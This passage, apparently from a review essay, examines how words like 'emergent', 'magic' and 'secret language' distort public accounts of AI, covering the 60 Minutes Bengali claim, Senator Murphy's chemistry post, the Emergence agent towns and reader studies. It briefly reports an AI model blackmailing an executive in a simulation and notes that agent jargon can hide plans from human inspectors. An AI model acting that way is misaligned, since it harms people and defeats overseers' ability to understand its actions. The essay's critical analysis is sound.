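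The "enchanted" part comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who described the modern world as disenchanted, meaning that people no longer believe in mysterious forces and think they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning fits this description awkwardly because it consists entirely of calculation, yet experts can't fully explain why it works.

Campolo and Crawford quote several researchers who compared machine learning to magic between 2012 and 2018. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called the success of deep learning "to a large extent ... still a kind of magic". Pedro Domingos wrote that successful machine learning takes a good deal of "black art". Ali Rahimi of Google spoke of "alchemy", but he meant it as a criticism of the field, much as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had in 1965. People who talk of magic may therefore be complaining that the machine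 is poorly understood or praising it, and Campolo and Crawford worry about the praise.

Campolo and Crawford distinguish enchanted determinism from ordinary hype, which covers up a product's failures. Enchanted determinism appears when a system succeeds, at least by the measures its makers chose. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the program played a move that *Wired* called beautiful and took as evidence of "rather mysterious talents". Campolo and Crawford reply that the program was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale beyond any human player, after training on a huge number of past games. They overstate this by adding that it analysed every possible move, since Go has far too many possible continuations for that. The error doesn't affect their main point, which is that a company had built an expensive system for a game with fixed rules, and the press described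 it as a genius.

### Accuracy without an explanation

Calling a Go program a genius does little harm, but talking that way about systems that classify people can do great harm. Campolo and Crawford examine a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tried to predict sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a simpler statistical model used those numbers to classify it. The model was correct 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, while human judges were correct 61% and 54% of the time.

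Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than people can detect. They suggested that hormones before birth might explain the link, but claimed only that their results were consistent with this theory. Their data covered white faces, two genders and two orientations. An accuracy score can't show whether the model relied on the shape of people's faces or on how they chose to present themselves in a dating profile. Campolo and Crawford object that the score was nonetheless used in place of an explanation. Wang and Kosinski defended publishing the study as a warning, saying that governments and companies already seemed to be using such tools.

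The same combination can protect whoever makes or uses a system. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan on a computer program's advice. The bank says the program is more accurate than its staff, which is a reason to rely on it. It also says nobody can explain how the program reached its decision, so the applicant has no reasoning to dispute. If the decision turns out to be wrong, the maker, who takes credit for the program's successes, can avoid blame by asking a question that Campolo and Crawford imagine, "how could we have known?"

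But a maker who honestly says "we don't know how it works" still knows much more than this defence implies. Perhaps nobody knows why certain numbers inside the network led to a refusal, but somebody knows which past loans went into the training data, what the program was trained to predict, how often it was wrong in tests and who decided to let it refuse people.

Campolo and Crawford support their argument with interviews, press reports and research papers, but they don't describe a case in which a company escaped liability this way. The defence could also backfire, because a court might decide that a company selling a product it doesn't understand should have tested it more carefully, as Ronald and Sipper recommended for their rubbish-collecting robot.

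Talk of magic is easier to document in advertising. Lupetti and Murray-Rust (2024), in *(Un)making AI Magic*, cite examples such as Runway, which introduced its products as "AI Magic Tools", and a directory of AI software that promised to make its users superhuman. They argue that such language hides how people make these systems and blurs the line between what the products do and what people imagine they do. But they don't want designers to remove all wonder. Film-makers can charm an audience with a cartoon character without persuading anyone that the character really thinks.

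Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview only partly fits the pattern. The company said that the model's hacking skills had "emerged", but it had also been measuring such skills and had published the results, so it could hardly claim that it couldn't have known.

### Strategic polysemy and glosslighting

Polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, is usually innocent. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) is about cases where someone gains from it. Many AI terms have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one, often borrowed from human psychology. A company can benefit when the public hears the everyday meaning, then say it meant the technical one if a critic objects.

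They call this practice "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting" (manipulating people into doubting their own judgement). It means using a word with a new technical definition to evoke its familiar meaning, while still being able to deny that meaning.

Glosslighting doesn't require anyone to intend deception. LaCroix and colleagues compare it to a political dogwhistle, a phrase with an innocent meaning for most people and a more objectionable one for a particular audience. People can spread a dogwhistle without knowing its second meaning. Similarly, a researcher may sincerely mean only the technical sense of a word, while the public hears the other sense and the researcher's employer benefits from the publicity.

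LaCroix and colleagues focus on whether the misunderstanding is foreseeable. Someone who needs a technical term can invent a new word or borrow a common one, and anyone who borrows a common one can expect outsiders to hear its common meaning. They therefore hold researchers collectively responsible when the consequences are serious and avoidable, and they don't accept scare quotes or footnotes as an excuse. Their definition of strategic polysemy is not entirely consistent. Early in the paper they define it by what a speaker intends, but later they say that "strategic" refers to foreseeable effects and to the incentives of institutions. Their argument relies mostly on the later definition, which makes "strategic" slightly misleading, since most people would take it to imply a plan.

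### "Hallucination" and "emergent" compared

A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. In AI, a hallucination is a false or invented output, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. LaCroix and colleagues object that a language model has no perceptions that could go wrong. They cite the headline "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans", a comparison that makes sense only if models and people do the same thing.

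A computer scientist used "hallucination" in 1982 for serious errors in a program that summarised texts, and researchers in image processing used it in 1985 and 1999 for invented details that could be useful. This history doesn't suggest that anyone planned to mislead people, but the word's everyday meaning is vivid and concerns the mind, and few readers could miss it.

"Emergent" has a weaker everyday meaning than "hallucination". People speak of emerging markets and of swimmers emerging from a lake, and neither phrase implies a mind. Someone might picture a hidden creature surfacing or a machine developing by itself, but "hallucination" leads far more directly to a human comparison. However, "emergent" makes it easier for a speaker to back away from a bold claim. Someone who has impressed an audience with an emergent ability can later say that the word meant only "not explicitly trained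 for", "absent in smaller models", or "a property of the whole network". A commenter in *the reality of emergence* accuses the word's defenders of a similar move, known as "motte and bailey", in which they make bold claims and fall back on a modest definition when challenged.

The speaker also benefits less obviously from "emergent" than from "hallucination." "Hallucination" may help a company by making a defect sound human and forgivable. "Emergent" could make a product sound powerful, but it could also suggest that the company isn't in control of it, which would do little to reassure a hospital or a regulator. The researchers who named "emergent misalignment" were describing a fault and had no product to promote, though a striking name may have won their paper more readers. LaCroix and colleagues discuss "hallucination" at length but include "emergence" only in a table of suggested replacements.

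An experiment could test whether the word "emergent" benefits the people who use it. Researchers could show two groups product announcements that are identical except that one calls a skill emergent and the other says the developers had not trained the model for it. They could then ask each group how capable the product seems, how much they would pay for it, and how much they would blame the company if the skill caused harm. If the group that read "emergent" would pay more or blame the company less, that would be evidence of a benefit.

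Company documents could also provide evidence. If a company called its product's skills emergent in press releases but avoided the word in contracts and safety reports, that would suggest it knew the word's effect on readers. The evidence would be stronger if the company defined the word narrowly when critics objected, then used it broadly again in its next advertisement.

LaCroix and colleagues do cite one relevant study, a 2025 marketing paper by Tully and colleagues, which found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. Tully's team suggested that companies might gain by targeting these customers, and that demystifying AI might make it less appealing. This gives companies a motive to keep AI mysterious, but it doesn't show that any particular word keeps it mysterious.

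### Honest ignorance

Critics of mystifying language sometimes replace it with phrases that sound more scientific but explain just as little. According to LaCroix and colleagues, a language model that invents a reference is "producing a statistically-likely sequence given its training distribution". But the model does the same when it gives a correct reference, so this doesn't explain why one reference is real and the other is not. By Yudkowsky's standard, the description is no better than "emergent", because it fits every possible output. "Mathematical optimisation" fails to explain AlphaGo's famous move for the same reason, because it is true of every move the program made, including the bad ones.

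Researchers cannot explain much of what large networks do, as Anthropic's attempts to trace a model's answers showed. A spokesperson who calls such a model "just statistics", or its unexpected behaviour "just a bug", implies that somebody understands it and could fix it as easily as an error in ordinary software. This could be more dangerous than talk of magic, since people who believe experts have everything under control may see no need for further tests.

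Campolo and Crawford accept part of this. They note that a surprising amount of human knowledge is hard to put into words, and that deep learning is not the only field with results nobody can explain. They also praise researchers who try to work out why networks make particular predictions, but warn that such explanations often come only after the harm is done. They object only to what people build on the admission of ignorance.

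The sentence "We don't yet know how this model adds large numbers" describes what a particular group of people don't know at a particular time. A listener can ask what the researchers have tried, or whether another team has done better. The sentence will become false when someone works out the answer, even if the model hasn't changed.

By contrast, "This model has a mysterious gift for arithmetic" presents the same ignorance as a feature of the model. The listener has nobody to question and no reason to expect an answer. "Emergent" has this effect whenever the speaker means "we can't explain this" but the audience hears a description of the model.

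Some systems have properties that limit what anyone can predict about them. The Game of Life is one example, and a neural network would be another if someone proved that no method could predict its behaviour faster than running it. Establishing such a limit takes a proof, or at least a long record of serious attempts. If one company's engineers can't explain their product after a few months of trying, that shows only that those engineers don't understand it.

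## How broadcasters, newspapers and legislators have retold unexpected behaviour

### The Bengali claim on *60 Minutes*

On 16 April 2023, the American television news programme *60 Minutes* broadcast interviews with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other Google staff. The CBS correspondent Scott Pelley told viewers that "the most mysterious" issue in AI was called "emergent properties", and that some systems were teaching themselves skills nobody had expected. His example, which Virtualization Review (2023) quotes in full, was a Google program that had adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know".

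James Manyika, a Google vice president, then said that after very little prompting in Bengali the program "can now translate all of Bengali", and that Google was now trying to reach a thousand languages. The broadcast showed someone asking questions in Bengali and the software answering in Bengali and English, but didn't name the software. BuzzFeed News identified it as PaLM, the language model behind Google's chatbot Bard. *60 Minutes* also promoted the segment in a Twitter post, which Futurism reproduced. The post began, "One AI program spoke in a foreign language it was never trained to know."

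This was false. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM listed Bengali in the training data. (She is not Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence*.) BuzzFeed News gives the share as 0.026%. Google trained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens, so this is about 203 million tokens. Even if each Bengali word took three tokens, that would fill more than 600 books of 100,000 words. Fox News gives a lower share, 0.006%, or about 47 million tokens, which would still fill about 150 such books.

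Manyika's remark about prompting probably misled viewers who didn't know the term. They could easily have thought that Google's staff typed in a few Bengali sentences and the program worked out the rest of the language. According to Mitchell, though, the prompts drew out what PaLM had already learned from Bengali text, which is ordinary elicitation. She added that no AI could speak a well-formed language it had never had access to.

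Jason Post, a Google spokesperson, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed to have left Bengali out of PaLM's training. Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate, answer questions, or carry information between languages while answering. Pichai had said much the same in 2022, when he demonstrated PaLM's Bengali at Google's annual conference. He said that PaLM had never seen "parallel sentences" in Bengali and English, meaning sentences paired with their translations. A more careful version of the claim was therefore already public when *60 Minutes* broadcast its own.

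| Claim about PaLM | Who made it | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Google did not train it to know Bengali | Pelley, and the programme's post on Twitter | False, because the training data contained Bengali |
| It can translate "all of Bengali" | Manyika | Impossible to assess, because he gave no test or score |
| It had never seen Bengali sentences paired with English translations | Pichai, in 2022 | Possible, but doubtful for a large collection of web text unless someone searched it |
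| Google did not set translation as a training task | Post | Plausible, since it describes ordinary pretraining |
| Nobody expected the skill | Pelley | Unsupported, because he cited no forecast |

Post's claim that PaLM could translate although Google had trained it only to continue text is the most likely to hold up. Here "not trained for" means that Google did not set out to teach the model translation, which is compatible with everything Mitchell found. This claim is much less astonishing than the broadcast version. Language models could already translate between other languages, so anyone who knew that the data included Bengali had some reason to expect Bengali translation too. The quality of the translation might still have been a surprise, given so little Bengali text, but Google would have had to publish its staff's predictions to show that.

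Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called Manyika's claim "unscoped" and "unsubstantiated" and asked how anyone had tested it. Her criticism seems right, because a translation test needs particular sentences, a scoring rule and preferably a comparison with other systems, and no test could cover a whole language. She also wrote that "emergent properties" was "the respectable way of saying AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that can learn on its own and outperform people at most tasks. That claim was weaker, because Post had used "emergent" for three specific skills. But a viewer who had just heard Pelley describe machines that teach themselves might well have understood the word as Bender did.

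### The "black box" answer

Pichai also told *60 Minutes* that people in the field call such a system a "black box", because they can't fully explain why it gave a certain answer or got one wrong. He added that researchers had some ideas and were getting better at understanding it. This was a fair summary, similar to what researchers at Anthropic have said about their own models.

Viewers heard PaLM's Bengali described as a mysterious skill, then heard about a black box, and had little reason to treat these as separate issues. Google could say where the Bengali came from, although nobody could say exactly how the model's weights produced a Bengali sentence.

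Pelley asked why Google had released something it didn't fully understand. According to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*, Pichai replied that we don't fully understand the human mind either. Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand", since companies don't release human minds as products. She told BuzzFeed News that executives who invite people to believe in mysterious emergent properties make it harder to regulate AI well or hold companies accountable. Campolo and Crawford had made a similar argument three years earlier.

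Other outlets then repeated the broadcast, and some attributed the false claim to Manyika instead of Pelley. Futurism wrote that Manyika had "admitted" that Google's AI had somehow learned a language that nobody had trained it on. Quartz wrote that he had discussed how a system "taught itself Bengali". In the quotation both outlets printed, Manyika said nothing about training data. Pelley had said that PaLM was "not trained to know" Bengali, but a reader of either article would have thought that a senior Google executive had confirmed it. The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, called Bard "an autodidact".

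Google gave its correction to BuzzFeed News, whose readers had not necessarily watched the programme. A CBS spokesperson did not comment on the record. Post also kept the phrase most likely to mislead, ending his statement by saying that PaLM "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". He presumably meant that no one had set translation as a task, but Pelley's viewers had been given a different meaning for nearly the same words.

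### Senator Murphy and ChatGPT's chemistry

Three weeks before the broadcast, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, made a similar claim about ChatGPT. In a post that Hot Air (2023) reproduces, he wrote that it had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry", which "wasn't built into the model" and which nobody had programmed it to learn. He added, "It decided to teach itself, then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked." He also warned that something was coming and "We aren't ready."

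AI researchers replied almost at once. Melanie Mitchell told Murphy that his description was "dangerously misinformed" and that "Every sentence is incorrect," VentureBeat reported. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the White House on AI policy, accused him of fear-mongering. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, asked him not to spread misinformation, Gizmodo reported. Mitchell was gentler in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, where she described Murphy as a politician she had long admired who had obviously seen something that disturbed him.

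Murphy gave no example of a chemistry problem, no score and no comparison with a textbook or a search engine, so nobody could check how advanced the chemistry was or whether ChatGPT had got it right. The Bengali story at least started from a demonstration that other people could watch.

Murphy was right that nobody had programmed ChatGPT to do chemistry, so "Every sentence is incorrect" goes a little too far. But he described ChatGPT as deciding to do by itself what people at OpenAI had done. They collected the training text, which must have included a good deal about chemistry, ran the software that adjusted the model's weights, and made the chatbot available to the public.

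Twitter users later added a correction that described ChatGPT as "a system of averages", according to Vice. That is also inaccurate, because predicting the next token involves far more than averaging. Someone who believed the note might expect ChatGPT to produce nothing better than a blend of existing chemistry texts, and would be unprepared for a model that solves a new problem correctly.

The difference affects which laws seem possible to a legislator. If ChatGPT really had decided to learn chemistry, Congress could regulate little except the machine's future decisions. If a company trained it on chemistry texts, Congress could ask what was in them, whether the company should have removed the most dangerous material, and how it tested the model before release. Murphy wanted people to take AI seriously, but his description left out most of the points where Congress could intervene.

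### A secret language that anyone could read

In September 2026, news organisations in many countries reported that AI systems had invented a secret language. The story came from Emergence, a New York company that had built simulated towns for AI agents. These agents are language models connected to software that lets them act over many steps, for example by sending messages or running code. In *Emergence World*, a paper about the platform, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) criticised most tests of agents for resembling exams that end within hours. They wanted to see how behaviour drifts over weeks.

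The language findings came from the company's second run. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes eighty agents in eight towns. Seven towns each used one developer's model, and the eighth mixed models from different developers. Over sixteen days, the agents voted on rules, earned and spent a currency, and built reputations. They also coined new expressions without being asked to, and other agents picked these up.

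Many of the expressions concerned trust, perhaps because the agents had reputations to lose:

- "Ledger remembers who", which agents running on Mistral's model repeated about 5,000 times, was a reminder that the town kept a record of what everyone did.
- "Name-first", among Claude agents, meant taking personal responsibility for a claim.
- "Cold read", in the mixed town, meant a check by someone with no stake in the result.
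- "Clean null", among OpenAI agents, meant that someone had looked for a signal and confirmed that there was none.
- "Forge-smith", among DeepSeek agents, meant an agent that builds tools for others.

A Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The phrase is hard to understand without knowing that "cold hands" were independent reviewers. The paper had been through three reviews and improved after each. SmarterArticles reasonably calls such language compression rather than a cipher, since a reader can recover the meaning from its parts.

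Some of the difficulty may have nothing to do with agents talking to each other. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compares AI-generated conversations with human writing and finds that leading models overuse constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and lifeless things as the subjects of sentences. The line about the paper that "ate" its reviewers has a lifeless subject, and another much-quoted line, from a DeepSeek agent, turns a noun into a verb in "a valve that can't be ghosted". Two sentences prove very little, but they suggest that some of the strangeness was already in the models' ordinary style.

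### Who found the messages unclear?

News reports gave different figures for how many messages were hard to follow. The Insider, a Russian-language news site that examined the company's full report, reported lower figures than SmarterArticles or Newsbeast, a Greek site that relied on Euronews.

| Agents' model | Share unclear, according to The Insider | Share unclear, according to SmarterArticles and Newsbeast |
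|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 40% | about 55% |
| OpenAI | 35% | about 50% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 30% | 40% or slightly more |
| DeepSeek | not given | about 20% |

The higher figures may be peaks and the lower ones averages over the whole run. SmarterArticles writes that the shares "reached" these levels in the first days, which would fit. If so, the story is less alarming, because the messages did not simply become harder to read over time, contrary to what many retellings implied.

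A more important disagreement is about who judged the messages. SmarterArticles credits human reviewers. The Insider reports that other language models judged them, under instructions to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning. It warns that the result is an automated estimate, not the share of messages that human researchers failed to decipher. The Insider is the better source here because it worked from the full report. If it is right, the percentages show how often a language model predicted that a person would be confused. Gupta and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment showed how much such ratings can depend on which model assigns them.

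Even an accurate rating of this kind would measure whether a newcomer could follow a message, not whether anyone could work it out. A newcomer to a hospital or a trading floor would fail the same test for a few weeks. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, took roughly this view. He compared the transcripts to *Finnegans Wake* and to the Irish comic novelist Flann O'Brien. According to *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, he also likened the expressions to slang and professional jargon, which bind a group together and can exclude outsiders.

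Niall Curry, a linguist at the University of Birmingham, suggested that the agents might be making communication more efficient and reducing computing costs. He also warned that people who can't follow an exchange between agents can't be sure what the agents have done. Satya Nitta, the company's executive chair, similarly said that being able to observe agents is not the same as being able to understand them.

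This is a serious concern because companies increasingly rely on reading what agents write to find out what they are doing, and an inspector who reads thousands of messages a day can't stop to decode each one. Slang could hide a harmful plan from that inspector equally well whether or not anyone intended it as a disguise.

### From dialect to conspiracy

The Guardian published the findings on 15 September under the headline "AI models chatting in 'surreal' dialect mixing poetic language and tech bro jargon", according to *Emergence coverage*, Emergence AI's list of its own press. The headline was strange but fairly accurate, since a dialect is a variety of an existing language.

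Within about a day, news outlets were calling the dialect secret. Euronews reported in the summary of *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) that up to half the messages became unintelligible to humans, although an automated judge had made that assessment. Tech Times UK called the jargon "codes" in its headline, *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026). In *La IA ya creó su propio idioma secreto*, Miranda (2026) told readers of the Spanish-language site Hipertextual that experts couldn't decipher the language, although Emergence had published translations of its best-known phrases. The file name of the article's picture included "terminator-skynet". Newsbeast went furthest, with a headline about algorithms conspiring behind their programmers' backs and an article that described the American models as the most "secretive".

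The Russian site InoSMI's translation of the Guardian article is an unusually clear example of how much a headline can change. The title in the page's code closely matches the original, including its references to a surreal dialect and a mixture of poetry and jargon, but the headline readers saw was "Experts sound the alarm: AI has invented its own secret language. Nobody asked it to."

The language was hardly secret, since Emergence recorded every message, gave transcripts to a linguist and discussed them with a newspaper. According to The Insider, Emergence's researchers noted that shared jargon is not in itself evidence of deliberate concealment. However, Emergence had not yet released the full transcripts when SmarterArticles wrote about the experiment, so other researchers couldn't check its interpretation. Emergence also benefited from the attention, and its press list has 42 pieces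 of coverage of the second run.

Careless headline writers are only partly to blame. *Science* asked why agents "invent their own language", and the research funder Schmidt Sciences had published *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), about a separate project, the day before the Guardian's article. That project set out to study how communication develops among groups of agents. Researchers had been running experiments of this kind for about a decade, so specialists had good reason to expect new conventions of some sort, though nobody had specified or could have forecast the phrase "ledger remembers who".

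### Facebook's negotiating bots, 2017

Journalists had told a very similar story nine years earlier. In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained two programs to bargain with each other over a set of items. The training rewarded good deals but not grammatical English, and the programs' messages became repetitive strings that worked as bargaining moves but looked like nonsense to people. According to SmarterArticles, the researchers didn't want this, so they changed the training to keep the messages closer to human language. News reports instead described a frightened company shutting down an AI that had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, a researcher then at Facebook, tried hard to correct them.

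In 2017 the programs' parameters changed during training, and their messages were odd because the reward people had chosen did not favour good English. The agents of 2026 ran on finished commercial models, so their phrases presumably spread through messages and stored notes, without any retraining. Their messages were mostly English, and outsiders could explain many of them.

The 2017 reports wrongly said the researchers acted out of panic, while many of the 2026 reports wrongly attributed a motive to the agents. Fact-checkers, including Snopes, had documented the 2017 errors by then, but other newsrooms still used the phrase "secret language" again.

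### A religion on Moltbook

Early in 2026, there were reports that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had founded a religion. A claim like this can be wrong before any journalist retells it, because it isn't obvious who wrote the posts. The person who runs an agent can give it a personality, suggest a subject or dictate the exact words. A post about a new faith might come from an agent that nobody had steered toward religion, from one whose owner had told it to start a cult, or from a person posting for fun.

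Emergence knew what instructions it had given its agents, but on an open network only the owners know, and an owner who wants an amusing screenshot to spread has a reason to keep quiet. Even an unprompted post would be weak evidence of anything surprising, since models train on a lot of religious writing and on science fiction about robots that worship. To show that the agents founded a religion by themselves, someone would need their instructions, their earlier messages and some evidence that people hadn't been posting through them. Popularity among the other accounts wouldn't show this either, because the same doubts apply to those accounts.

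Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about Moltbook in *Into the mist* (2026), published in his newsletter, Import AI. He imagines people sending out agents as "emissaries" and hopes that technology will stop the agents from being "swayed by the alien conversations they will be having with their true peers". This is an effective image of the future, but as a description of Moltbook it assumes that the agents were talking to one another and not passing on what their owners had told them to say, which is what most needed checking.

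### How policy documents put it

Texts written for governments have generally been more careful. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an influential proposal for regulating the most capable models, Markus Anderljung and colleagues describe an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. The term refers to what people fail to predict or notice, and doesn't require a model to have taught itself anything. It leads naturally to a recommendation that companies test their models more thoroughly.

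The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines emergent capabilities by how hard they are to predict, specifically for someone who knows exactly how the developers set up the training. By that standard, the journalists' surprise about Bengali wouldn't count, because they evidently didn't know what was in PaLM's training data, and someone who did could have made a reasonable guess.

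Both documents distinguish "unforecast" from "self-taught", but they distinguish it less carefully from "unnoticed". Anderljung and colleagues put unforecast and unnoticed abilities under one heading, and the International AI Safety Report's example of emergence is a jump in arithmetic that came from a better prompt. Better forecasts would help with an ability that will appear in the next model, but not with one that a current model has and nobody has thought to test. To find the second kind, a regulator would want outside testers who try many kinds of prompts, and repeated tests after release as users find new prompts.

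A legislator who reads only the phrase "unexpected capabilities" might still imagine something like the AI Murphy described, which taught itself chemistry. Neither text encourages this, but it would help to say that such abilities come from training people designed and data people collected.

### What changes in the retelling

The training data is usually the first detail lost in retelling. In Pichai's 2022 version, PaLM had been trained on Bengali text but not on translations. Bengali later became a language it was "never trained to know". Murphy's post left out the chemistry texts in the training data. The detail is easy to lose because it is dull and makes the story less surprising. A program that translates Bengali is useful, but it seems less mysterious once people know it was trained on hundreds of books' worth of Bengali.

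Retellings also tend to turn "not predicted" into "not explainable". An unexpected skill may have a simple explanation that nobody had thought to look for, such as a missing reward for good English, and people can expect a behaviour without being able to explain it. When a retelling uses "mysterious" for both unpredicted and unexplained behaviour, readers cannot easily tell which one the researchers meant. The word "emergent" adds to the confusion because some of its senses concern prediction and others explanation.

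The most striking change in these retellings is that the system becomes the one who decides. In one, ChatGPT "decided to teach itself", and in Newsbeast's, algorithms conspired. The Guardian reported a "digital arson spree" by an "AI Bonnie and Clyde" in Emergence's first run, in the spring of 2026. According to Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company had supplied actions such as arson to the agents as tools. The agents did use them, and a report that left this out would also be misleading. But readers who don't know that people supplied arson as an option will probably conclude that the agents thought of it themselves.

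None of these changes is inevitable. ČT24 kept to the claim that scientists often find agents' abbreviations hard to follow, and included the linguists' views. The Ukrainian site bzh.life retold the Guardian's article and still told readers that the agents had developed jargon, not a separate language, and that the study did not show AI out of control. The Insider checked the original report and found out who had judged the messages, which changed the meaning of every percentage in the story.

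## What studies show about how lay readers take such language

The press cases show what journalists and politicians wrote about unexpected abilities, but not what their readers came to believe. To test whether "emergent" misleads people, researchers could give two groups the same text, with the word in only one version, and ask both how the system got its ability. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest experiments vary anthropomorphic language, which attributes human traits such as wanting or understanding to something that isn't human. Other studies record how people describe AI in their own words, or how students explain traffic jams and flocks of birds. All of these studies provide indirect, and in some cases very indirect, evidence of how readers understand "emergent".

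### The same articles in two wordings

Critics of human-like descriptions of AI usually assume that these change what readers think. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption. They collected 900 responses from people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept the 815 people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, and excluded anyone who had a computing degree or had taken a course on AI.

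Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles, either about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix and products on Amazon. The articles on language models were an explainer, a magazine feature and OpenAI's announcement of a new model. Hou and colleagues edited each set into two versions. The human-like version used verbs that people associate with human activity and presented the system as the one acting. The plain version used more neutral verbs and presented the system as a tool that people use. For example, models in the human-like version of the feature struggle with addition and then "have an epiphany", while in the plain version their accuracy stays low "before all of a sudden improving".

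Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare the two versions on the resulting thirteen measures. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the wording has an effect than if it has none, or the reverse. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can provide evidence that there is no effect. They treat a factor below 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

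With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures, with factors between about 4 and 9. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will become as good as human teachers. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on six.

A fifth group of 97 people read unedited extracts about the dangers of AI, including a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which Claude blackmailed an executive. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of more than 147,000. So one session of reading can change people's views, and the experiment could detect such a change.

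| What people read | Readers | Change in worry about losing control | Change in confidence in safety testing | Change in opinion of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
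| Dangers of AI | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Participants answered different questions about control and testing before and after reading, so a fall of 0.75 doesn't mean that an article reassured anyone, and only the differences between rows are informative. People who read about language models ended up more worried about losing control than people who read about recommendation systems, whichever wording they saw. The gap averages 0.37 points, about three times the gap between the two wordings of the articles on language models. Hou and colleagues don't report a statistical test of this difference, but it fits their conclusion that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

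### How much the result rules out

A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. Hou and colleagues assumed that a typical effect would be about an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point question. When they repeated the analysis with half that size, no measure showed an effect of wording, but the evidence against one was much weaker. The number of measures that favoured no effect fell from seven to two for language models, and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The study is therefore decent evidence that human-like wording doesn't shift opinions by half a point in one sitting, but it provides little evidence about a shift of a tenth of a point.

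For language models, the inconclusive measures include worry about losing control and how much blame the AI system itself deserves. These are the two closest to the fear that lay readers will imagine a machine acting by itself. Readers of the human-like version ended up slightly more worried about losing control than readers of the plain one, but the difference could easily be chance.

The comprehension test may also have affected the comparison. The study collected 200 responses to each version of the articles on language models, but the final analysis excluded 38 for the plain version and 25 for the human-like one. If that difference wasn't due to chance, the plain version may have been harder to follow, which would be a drawback of writing that way.

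Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers start using human-like language themselves. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of someone chatting with a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that people used more of these phrases after reading about the dangers of AI. But the Bayes factor they give is 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own standard, and in the next paragraph they call a factor of 2.893 weak. Unless the number is a misprint, the result is much less certain than they say. The two pictures were also different, so the second picture itself may have led to more human-like descriptions. There is better evidence, with a Bayes factor of about 18, that the wording of the articles on language models made no difference to how people wrote.

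### Mystery in both versions

The experiment can't show whether enchanted determinism, or any other talk of AI as magical and beyond explanation, affects readers, because both versions of the articles on language models describe the models as mysterious. Both versions say that "nobody fully understands" the models, quote a computer scientist who finds their skill with language "very mysterious", and report that GPT-4 surprised the people who made it.

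The word "emerge" also appears in the plain version. There, a scientist says it is hard to explain why "certain properties emerged when they did", whereas in the human-like version he says this of why models "developed certain abilities when they did". Hou and colleagues evidently regarded "emerged" as the neutral choice, which is reasonable because the verb doesn't attribute thoughts or wishes to anything. But if lay readers take it to mean that a machine is developing by itself, the plain version contained a little of what the researchers were trying to remove, which would make the two versions harder to tell apart.

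The extracts about danger also mention "an emergent capacity for deception", but alongside nuclear weapons, blackmail and killer robots, so nobody can tell what effect the word "emergent" had on readers.

### Trust in products that don't exist

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) focused on trust in an earlier experiment, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They invented sixteen AI products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one human-like and one plain. For each pair, participants saw a human-like pitch for one product and a plain pitch for the other, and said which product they would trust more. The experiment had two rounds and 954 participants in all.

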